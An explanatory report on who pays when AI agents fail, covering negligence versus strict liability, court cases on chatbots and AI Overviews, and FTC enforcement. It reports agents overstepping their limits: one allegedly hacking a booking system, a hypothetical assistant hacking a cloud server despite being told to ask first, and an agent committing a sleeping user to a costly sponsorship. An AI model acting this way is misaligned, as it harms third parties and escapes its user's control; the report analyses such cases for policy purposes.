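# Liability for AI Agent Failures: Does Making Deployers Pay Make Agents Safer?

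## What agent liability is and how it is supposed to improve safety

Agent liability is the legal responsibility of companies and people for harm caused by an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, buying goods or changing records, as well as answering questions. It is not a legal person and has no money, so the business that uses it, the company that built it or the person it harmed bears the cost of its mistakes. Lawyers want liability rules to compensate victims and discourage the conduct that hurt them. The second aim matters for AI safety because a company that pays for its agents' failures has a reason to prevent them.

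Suppose a clothing shop uses an AI agent to handle returns. A customer asks whether she can still return a $200 coat bought seven weeks ago. Company policy allows thirty days, but the agent promises her a full refund. She posts the coat, an employee refuses the refund, and either she or the shop must bear the $200 loss. It will probably be the shop. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's bad advice.

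The shop then has to decide what to do about the agent. It could pay and change nothing, which is cheap if the mistake is rare. It could rewrite the agent's instructions or have an employee approve every refund that falls outside the policy. Or it could add a warning under the chat window that answers may be wrong, hoping that the next customer will have to bear her own loss. Whether liability makes agents safer depends a good deal on how often firms change the instructions or require approval instead of adding a warning.

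### Who is involved, and what can go wrong

The shop is the deployer, the business that uses an AI system with customers or in its own operations. It probably got the underlying AI model from a model provider rather than building it, perhaps through other companies that supply the agent's tools or assemble the finished product. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists seven kinds of participant and notes that one company can fill several of the roles.

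Agents can also harm outsiders, people who have no contract with any of these companies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that unhappy users can put some pressure on a seller by switching to a competitor, but outsiders lack this leverage because they aren't customers.

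Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can act without the user approving each step. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, illustrates the difference with two requests. A user who asks a model to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. A user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight may hear nothing until the agent has compared airlines, entered the payment details and bought the ticket. Yao also retells a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay that, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

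The promise about the coat was a hallucination, a falsehood that an AI system states as fact. Agents also mishandle money directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models in a simulation of airline customer service in which the agent could change bookings and issue refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

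They define reliability as how consistently a system does what its users and deployer expect. They break it into consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (performance that holds up when a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"), predictability (stated confidence that matches actual success) and safety, by which they mean only that failures do limited damage. The formula for consistent outcomes shows how little any one of these measures covers. The researchers run a task five times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that gets a refund right every time scores 1, but so does an agent that gets it wrong every time, while one that gets it right about half the time scores close to 0.

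Controllability is how well people can limit, monitor, stop and correct a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines control similarly, as monitoring a system after it is created and intervening where needed. A deployer can improve controllability without making the agent more reliable. If the shop makes an employee approve unusual refunds, the agent is as prone to error as before, but the employee can catch an error before the refund is paid.

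Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. If the shop's agent promised the refund because its training had rewarded pleased customers over correct answers, the $200 error would be a small symptom of misalignment, though to the customer it would look the same as an ordinary hallucination. Developers might still keep control of a misaligned system by putting enough safety measures around it, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

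The worry about more capable agents is catastrophic risk, meaning harm so large that no firm or insurer could compensate for it. One possible cause is loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies, covering systems available up to mid-2025, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the event is. Systems have also changed since then.

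### Three ways a failure becomes a cost

The customer can bring a private claim for compensation. She might argue that the shop broke a contract, or she might rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, and argue that the shop carelessly misled her. The person who lost a place in the fitness class would need tort, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Either way, the claimant has to bring the claim herself, and she may not bother over a coat. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a standalone defence.

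A regulator can act without waiting for the customer. Consumer law forbids unfair or deceptive practices, meaning business conduct that misleads consumers or injures them in ways they cannot reasonably avoid. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains how this applies to AI agents. A business is responsible for what its AI agent does, as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate consumers, so the penalty can be far larger than any one customer's loss. The guidance includes an example similar to the coat case, in which an agent sometimes overlooks a shop's extended returns policy. The CMA expects the business to correct the agent's prompts and workflows quickly, and to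 have someone with suitable experience regularly review its exchanges with customers.

Product liability makes producers pay for harm from defective products, such as appliances, cars and medicines. Victims can claim against a company they never dealt with, and they usually must prove that the product was defective, but not that the producer was careless. Countries differ on how far product liability extends to AI. Singapore's rules do not cover losses from AI, according to IMDA. The European Union's expanded directive covers defects in AI systems that producers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

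### Negligence and strict liability

If a driver hits a pedestrian, the driver is liable under negligence only if they caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care, for example by driving drunk, texting or speeding. Otherwise, the pedestrian bears the loss. Under strict liability, the driver pays even if they took reasonable care.

Weil uses this example to show how narrow the negligence inquiry is. Courts do not ask whether the trip was worth the danger to other people, or whether a lighter car would have done. In AI cases, he expects courts to ask whether a company applied well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes the same point in economic terms. Once an injurer has met the standard of care, any remaining harm falls on the victim, so a negligence rule may do little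 to stop people from driving too much, or a firm from running too many agents. Under strict liability, however, a victim who is sure of compensation has less reason to be careful.

IMDA's working group of more than twenty members of Singapore's legal community applied both rules to a harder case than the coat. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact step. She then has it book a popular class, for which booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document stored with a cloud company whose service is down, so the agent hacks the company's servers to get the document, exposing other people's files. Some of those people later lose money to identity thieves. The agent's log records its reasoning that the hack is a high-impact action, and also that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up.

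A negligence claim faces difficulties at nearly every stage. The victims are strangers to the company that supplied the agent, so it may not owe them a duty of care. Alice gave sensible instructions, and the cloud company had industry-standard security. A court might also treat hacking as too remote from the ordinary risks of a booking assistant, although some of the lawyers replied that everyone already knows agents behave unexpectedly. The group accepted that the incident could have happened even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. The cloud company and the victims of identity theft would then bear their own losses.

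Under the strict liability rule the group sketched, a victim could claim compensation from any of a defined set of companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Some members objected that this would expose companies to open-ended losses and treat those that had invested in testing and guardrails the same as those that had not. Others thought a company that releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable should be liable even if it had been careful.

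For now, US courts seem more likely to apply negligence than strict liability to claims against AI makers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still change how companies behave, since it has already pushed them towards better testing and controls in computer security.

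### From failure to safety

For liability to reduce catastrophic risk, seven things have to happen in order, and the sequence can break at any of them.

1. A failure occurs. An agent that is dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone costs its deployer nothing in damages.
2. Someone notices. A customer whom an agent wrongly tells that she has no right to a refund may simply believe it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, has a category for errors that nobody spots before they affect other people or later actions.
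3. The law assigns the cost to a firm. The claimant may be unable to prove which company's component caused the loss. She may also have accepted terms that disclaim it, and IMDA's group feared that each company would disclaim in turn until the user carried everything.
4. The firm expects to pay. What matters here is the internalised share, the fraction of the harm a firm causes that the firm itself expects to pay for. If fifty customers each lose $200 and only one claims and wins, the share is 2%.
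5. The firm invests in reliability and control. It will do so only where that is cheaper than the liability it avoids, on the usual economic model, and lawyers and disclaimers compete for the same money.
6. The investment makes agents safer. This is harder than it sounds: across two years of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability while accuracy rose much faster. They also warn that developers can optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults.
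7. The gain carries over to more capable agents. A cap on refunds is useless for an agent that manages servers, though a working procedure for monitoring agents and shutting them down might transfer.

Optimists such as Weil argue that strict liability would make a firm bear the full social cost of its agents, so the firm would keep adding precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. They think the firm is better placed than a regulator to find those precautions, which could include alignment research and pre-release tests that would also help with more capable systems.

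Sceptics reply that a firm pays only for errors that somebody can see and prove, so it will mostly fix those. Rabanser and colleagues caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. A catastrophe would also cost far more than any company could pay.

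## How a customer's claim makes the deployer pay

Jake Moffatt is a real counterpart to the customer with the coat. On 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that people who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the airline's site, which said the discount was not available after the trip.

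Moffatt bought the outward ticket that day and the return ticket five days later, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until the following February, when an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided it on written submissions in February 2024.

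### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had not named a legal theory, so Rivers supplied one. Negligent misrepresentation is the tort of carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it and loses by it. It has five elements:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant made it negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
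5. The reliance caused a loss.

The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer, and its own web page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, which established the loss.

The remaining questions were whether Air Canada had been careless and whether the customer had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Air Canada argued that the right answer was available elsewhere on its site. But it did not explain why a customer should trust the page called "Bereavement travel" more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers found the reliance reasonable. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although neither side had offered evidence of what care it took.

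Damages for this tort put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement. Rivers calculated that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and awarded the difference, C$650.88. The calculations contain two ten-dollar errors, both against Moffatt. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada wanted to deduct a C$200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but could not show that Moffatt had accepted it.

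### The chatbot as a separate person

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Rivers, not the airline, spelled out the implication that made the case famous: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in a few lines. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window.

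This was hardly new law. Sookman, whose textbook on computer law has been quoted by Canadian and Hong Kong judges, points to a US appeals court that in 1972 held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. On this view, a program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

Moffatt's win is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal do not bind any court. Air Canada told Rivers nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Sookman cites a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that it was not built with AI. Sookman thinks the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had set up and tested the chatbot, and arguing that the answer was wrong but not negligent. Nobody knows whether that argument would have succeeded. If it succeeds for a later defendant, companies will have a reason to test their chatbots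 and keep records of the tests. A company that, like Air Canada, offers no evidence of care is treated much as it would be under strict liability.

Air Canada also argued that terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, protected it from the claim. Rivers held that the airline had not proved this defence because it did not file the relevant part of the tariff. An airline that files the relevant terms could still try the same defence.

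### The clinic's chatbot in Hamm

Courts have since dealt with chatbots that do run on AI. The case closest to Moffatt's comes from Hamm in Germany, where the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic-treatment business. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 the chatbot on the business's website told a questioner that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When the questioner rephrased, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the website itself had never said they had.

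The business made a more careful version of the argument that Rivers had attributed to Air Canada. It argued that its chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on any particular answer. It also argued that no one could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. An outside developer had built the chatbot and, according to the business, trained it only on the clinic's own accurate web pages.

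The Higher Regional Court rejected all of this on 12 May 2026. It treated the chatbot as a technical means the business used to talk to patients, and found that the business had enough control over the chatbot because it had been able to fix it. After the association complained, the business had switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from its answers. The judges also relied on an earlier case about software that assembled contracts without human help, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the software's output as the operator's own conduct.

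The claim was for an injunction under unfair-competition law, so the association did not have to prove carelessness. But the judges added that the clinic would also have lost under a duty-of-care test. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful business would have foreseen the question and the risk that the chatbot might hallucinate the answer. It would also have fixed the problem before launch, since the fix turned out to be easy. This reasoning gives deployers more guidance than anything in Moffatt's case, because it implies that they should test the questions their customers are bound to ask. It does not require them to make a chatbot generally reliable, and the clinic did not do so. Its fix was a filter on one word, which would not stop the chatbot from inventing a price.

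The business had to pay €260 towards the association's costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repeat. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses the ruling alongside Moffatt's and describes early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as fixed web pages. But the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June.

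### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Unlike Moffatt and the clinic's patients, who were dealing with the company whose chatbot misinformed them, the claimants in Munich were outsiders. In January 2026, a search for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. Google's own autocomplete had offered that combination. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices for phone calls that never happened and frequent name changes. The system had mixed the publisher up with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

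Under German law, search engines had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation, because they only point to other people's pages. Google argued that the same rule covered AI Overviews. On 28 May, Munich's regional court rejected that argument and held Google directly liable for the overviews as its own content (LG München I, 2026).

The judges gave several reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and most importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms. Google could also check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, but it cannot check the truth of a stranger's web page that way. People need search engines to find their way around the internet but can manage without AI Overviews, so the judges saw no reason to extend the special protection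 for search to overviews. Finally, the publisher could hardly sue the owners of the linked pages for things they had never written, so if Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the victim of a less obvious one would have nobody to sue.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links to check. The court replied with a rule from German press law that a publisher is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An AI Overview is likewise complete in itself, and this one gave readers no reason to check it because it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The label "AI overview" was evidently not enough. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

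The judges did not decide whether Google must prevent false overviews from the start or only check them after a complaint. They did not need to, because the publisher had complained on 2 February and a search eight days later still brought up a similar text. The publisher had complained by letter and email, and then through Google's online form after Google replied that it could not process the email. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) notes that the publisher and its subsidiary failed on two statements, one because they had not proved it false and the other because it appeared in neither overview.

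The order is an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and the publisher received no damages. Google has appealed, and told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). No decision on the appeal had appeared by early December 2026. Another recent ruling supports Google's position. In early June, a regional court in Berlin heard a trademark claim over AI-generated text about imitation perfumes (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (2026), the court treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability.

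Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on the Munich view, citing Hamm and 2025 rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. That conclusion seems a little early, given the Berlin decision. The Federal Court of Justice does not hear appeals in interim proceedings, so if it settles the matter soon, it will probably do so through the Hamm case. Such a ruling would help clarify liability for company chatbots, but might leave the question open for search summaries.

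### Cases that companies won

Google won the Frankfurt case, in which a surgeon objected to an AI Overview. The court accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but found this one was not false.

OpenAI's win in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in the US state of Georgia in May 2025, is more useful to deployers. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation, and Walters sued for defamation. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, recounts that Riehl knew ChatGPT hallucinates and had seen several warnings about it. Riehl also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. The court held that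 a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as fact. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that this was one of three independent grounds, so OpenAI's win did not depend on the warnings alone.

In China, a man surnamed Liang asked an AI app about a university, and the app made up a campus. When Liang produced evidence against this, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost in January 2026, and the judgment is final. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI is not a legal person. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the app's promise did not count as a promise by the company. The court applied a fault-based test, under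 which a wrong answer alone does not create liability.

Rivers and the Hangzhou judges agreed that a chatbot is not a legal person, but Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were the airline's, while the Hangzhou judges concluded that there was no promise. The facts make this difference less stark. Moffatt asked an airline about its own refund rules, which the airline knew and could have checked. Liang asked a general-purpose app about somebody else's campus, and no sensible person would expect the app's developer to be bound by a 100,000-yuan bet. A shop's returns agent is much more like the airline's chatbot.

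### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, Assembly Bill No. 316 (2025) rules out the autonomy defence, the argument that the machine acted on its own. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

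The statute, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, removes one defence but creates no new liability, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation or foreseeability, or that someone else was at fault.

A defendant could, in effect, still make part of the autonomy argument by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. In IMDA's example, an assistant hacks a cloud company to book a fitness class. Its supplier could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a booking assistant hacking a server. That argument should get weaker as such incidents accumulate. It would not have helped the clinic in Hamm, where the judges thought the hallucination was obvious in advance.

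### Warnings and careless customers

Suppose the clothing shop chooses the cheap option and puts "Answers may be wrong" under the chat window. Whether this notice saves the shop $200 depends on the kind of claim and what the customer knew.

Deployers have fared badly when their only defense was that people know AI makes mistakes. The clinic in Hamm, like Google, made this argument. The judges in Hamm knew of no evidence for it, and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's because they expect machines to make fewer errors. They also doubted that the clinic would have installed a chatbot if it believed its customers distrusted chatbots.

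An actual warning is a better defence, at least against negligent misrepresentation, because it bears on whether the customer's reliance was reasonable. Rivers reasoned that Moffatt had no way to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. A notice beside the chat would have told Moffatt. But a shop that offers an agent so that customers need not read the returns page can't easily complain that they didn't read it. The argument that Google's feature would be useless if users had to check everything applies whether or not there is a standard warning. Walters lost, but the facts were unusually good for OpenAI, since Riehl was suspicious from the start and never acted on the false accusation. Most customers, by contrast, will have believed the agent even if they noticed the warning.

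A specific notice would probably protect the shop better than a general one. If the shop writes that the agent cannot approve returns after thirty days, a customer who relies on such an approval looks careless. She is also less likely to post the coat, so the notice prevents some of the harm. A general warning that answers may be wrong mostly moves the loss to her.

The shop could instead put an exclusion in its terms and conditions. Because this is a contractual defence, the shop has to produce the terms and show that they cover the claim, and a court may still strike them out under consumer law. The defence works only against people who agreed to the terms, which the Munich publisher had not. A warning to readers can still matter in an outsider's defamation claim, as it did in Walters, because defamation depends on what the reader would have understood.

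Customers can also undermine their own claims. Someone who had read the thirty-day rule on the receipt would struggle to show that she reasonably believed the agent. The same is probably true of someone who pressures the agent into promising a free coat. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions, since the questions about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick were neutral. In California, a deployer could offer such behaviour as evidence of comparative fault, which ordinarily reduces an award by the claimant's share of the blame.

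Most of these defences concern statements that someone believed. If the shop's agent charges the customer's card twice, she has not relied on anything, so a warning about wrong answers is irrelevant. She would claim the money back as an unauthorised charge or a breach of contract. Every case here was a dispute over text that the system had produced, not over an action such as charging a card.

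## How regulators punish agent failures as unfair or deceptive practices

A consumer regulator can act for everyone a faulty agent has harmed, including customers who would never sue over a $200 coat. If only one customer in fifty would have claimed, a regulator that makes the shop repay every harmed customer raises the share of the losses that the shop bears from 2% to 100%. A fine could raise it further.

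Regulators have seldom punished agent failures as unfair or deceptive practices. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly pursues companies for what they claim about AI products. Italy's competition authority has investigated hallucinations directly, but it accepted warnings and a few technical promises instead of imposing fines. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose large fines and has told businesses what it expects of their agents. American states have taken some of the most direct action over what AI systems did, rather than how companies advertised them.

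### Deception and unfairness under US law

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and each adjective has its own test.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a representation or omission, or engaged in a practice, that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes this as the FTC's longstanding test. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that any consumer was actually deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. The company's motive is also irrelevant, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), published by the think tank TechFreedom.

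The promise about the coat seems to meet this test. The shop, through its agent, told the customer she could have a refund. A reasonable customer would believe that, and this customer posted the coat because of it. The FTC would be unlikely to open a case over one coat, but it might if the agent gave hundreds of customers the same answer.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury if enough people suffer them. This test suits an agent's actions better than the test for deception does. If the shop's agent charges every tenth customer twice, many people lose money and could have done nothing to prevent it, even though nobody believed a false statement. The shop would have to argue that the agent's benefits, such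 as faster service, outweigh the errors, which would be hard if a simple check for duplicate charges would have kept the benefits and removed the errors.

The FTC could therefore treat an unreliable agent as an unfair practice, but it does not seem eager to. After the agency withdrew an order against an AI writing service in December 2025, Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concluded that the FTC would want evidence of consumer harm before using its unfairness power.

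### What a first violation costs

Even if the FTC won its case against the shop, it might not collect any money. The agency used to routinely ask federal courts to make companies repay their customers, relying on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows courts to issue injunctions. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A lower court had ordered a group of payday lenders to pay $1.27 billion, and the justices held unanimously that the power to grant injunctions does not include ordering refunds or taking away profits.

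The FTC can still get a court to stop the conduct. It has other ways to obtain money, but they fit an agent's mistake badly:

- If the company broke a specific FTC rule, such as the rule on telemarketing, the agency can seek refunds, and also civil penalties if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule. No FTC rule deals with AI agents as such.
- If the company broke only Section 5, the FTC can first win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue for refunds. It has to convince the court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A shop whose agent hallucinated a returns policy could probably defeat that claim.
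- If the company later violates a final order, it owes civil penalties of up to about $50,000 per violation.
- The company can agree to pay as part of a settlement.

The FTC can also seek penalties for a first offence, but only if the company knew that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in an earlier litigated case. For a deployer with a clean record, the likely federal consequences of an unintended hallucination are legal fees and an order to stop. Because the order makes a second failure expensive, it might give the shop a stronger reason to fix its agent than the original case did.

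### What the FTC has charged companies with

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool using material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing well. The FTC's final order of August 2025 did not require Workado to pay anything, but it bars the company from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

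Workado can comply by improving the detector or by removing the accuracy figure from its website. The FTC would have had no case of this kind if Workado had advertised the detector's actual accuracy of 53%.

Air AI marketed conversational AI and related business opportunities to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company falsely promised substantial earnings, misrepresented its services' performance and refused to honor guaranteed refunds. Because the complaint also alleged violations of the telemarketing and business-opportunity rules, the FTC could seek money despite *AMG Capital*. The proposed settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but Air AI's operators have to pay only $50,000, or about 0.3%, because they cannot afford the rest. They are judgment-proof beyond that amount, so a larger judgment would not make them pay more. The settlement also bans them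 from selling business opportunities.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes two other cases that follow the pattern. FBA Machine and its owner guaranteed that customers would earn money from online shops run with AI-powered software. The FTC put customers' losses at more than $15 million, and the proposed settlement imposes a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended based on the defendants' ability to pay. In the "Active Listening" case, a media conglomerate and two smaller companies sold an AI-powered advertising service that supposedly picked up conversations through people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of email lists from data brokers, resold at a markup. The conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two companies $25,000 each.

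None of these four cases concerned an AI system that misinformed a deployer's customer or took a harmful action. In the "Active Listening" case, the advertised technology was not in use. The cases may still improve safety indirectly, since a company must at least measure accuracy to substantiate claims about it, but this applies only to companies that choose to make such claims.

The FTC's treatment of Rytr points the same way. Rytr's AI writing service could generate customer reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had given users the means to deceive people and that mass-producing reviews without regard for accuracy was unfair. Rytr accepted an order that barred it from offering a review-writing service. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to revisit orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and on 22 December the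 FTC set aside the Rytr order, finding that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act. As DiResta recounts, nobody had alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know its users would break the law.

That reasoning protects the maker of a general-purpose tool from responsibility for what strangers might do with it. It offers a deployer less protection, because a shop's agent speaks to customers on the shop's behalf. DiResta nevertheless sees the FTC retreating more broadly, cutting back enforcement over what AI products can do while still pursuing false claims about them.

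### The proposed statement on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on when inaccurate AI output breaks the law. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mainly addresses the risk that companies secretly train their systems to serve ideological goals. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the FTC to issue such a statement.

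The FTC reasons that AI companies have stated or implied to the public that their systems are designed to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. Users therefore expect systems designed to answer truthfully, and a company may be deceiving them if it steers its system towards some other goal without telling them. Arnold & Porter quote the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices".

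According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not think that hallucinations, or wrong outputs caused by the limits of the technology, raise Section 5 issues "in and of themselves", but a company that misstates how often they occur may be deceiving its users. The blog notes that this departs from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's past guidance on chatbots in consumer finance.

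The distinction makes more sense for a model provider than for a deployer. When a provider sells access to a chatbot, the representation at issue is what it told users about the chatbot, and occasional errors don't make that false if the provider was candid about them. When a shop's agent describes the shop's refund policy, the answer is itself the shop's representation. Motive is irrelevant to deception, and a hallucinated policy misleads the customer as much as a deliberate lie. The FTC addressed its proposal to companies that market AI systems, so the shop may not be able to rely on it. Arnold & Porter nonetheless thinks that businesses that fine-tune or deploy someone else's model could face enforcement for steering. If a shop quietly instructed its agent to talk customers out of valid refund claims, the FTC could easily pursue it without a new policy.

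A company can avoid liability for steering by disclosing it. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a single notice that later marketing contradicts. The disclosure has to be more prominent and persistent the more that what the system is designed to do differs from what users expect.

Sayyed accepts the proposal's hallucination distinction and wants the FTC to expand it, but disputes that the whole industry has made one implied promise. The FTC drew much of its evidence from slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket". Under its own 1983 policy, these would count as puffery, meaning exaggeration that no ordinary customer takes seriously. The FTC also cited a report that users accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show reliance but doesn't show what users believe about a system's training, and that they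 might equally expect a system that balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

Sayyed also complains that the FTC applies its principle selectively. The agency's examples of deception include "equity" and avoiding disparate impact (worse outcomes for a protected group, even if unintended). But a footnote exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. A user who gets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. The exemption helps developers who restrict dangerous uses, but Sayyed finds no basis for it in deception law.

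The civil-liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the statement altogether (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, 2026). They argue that developers have no unaltered, purely truthful model to distort. After a model has learned statistical patterns from text, developers have to train it further before it can hold a useful conversation, and this involves choosing which answers are better. The groups regard those choices as speech protected by the First Amendment. They compare the statement to a federal agency telling newspapers that put ideology ahead of accuracy to change their editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

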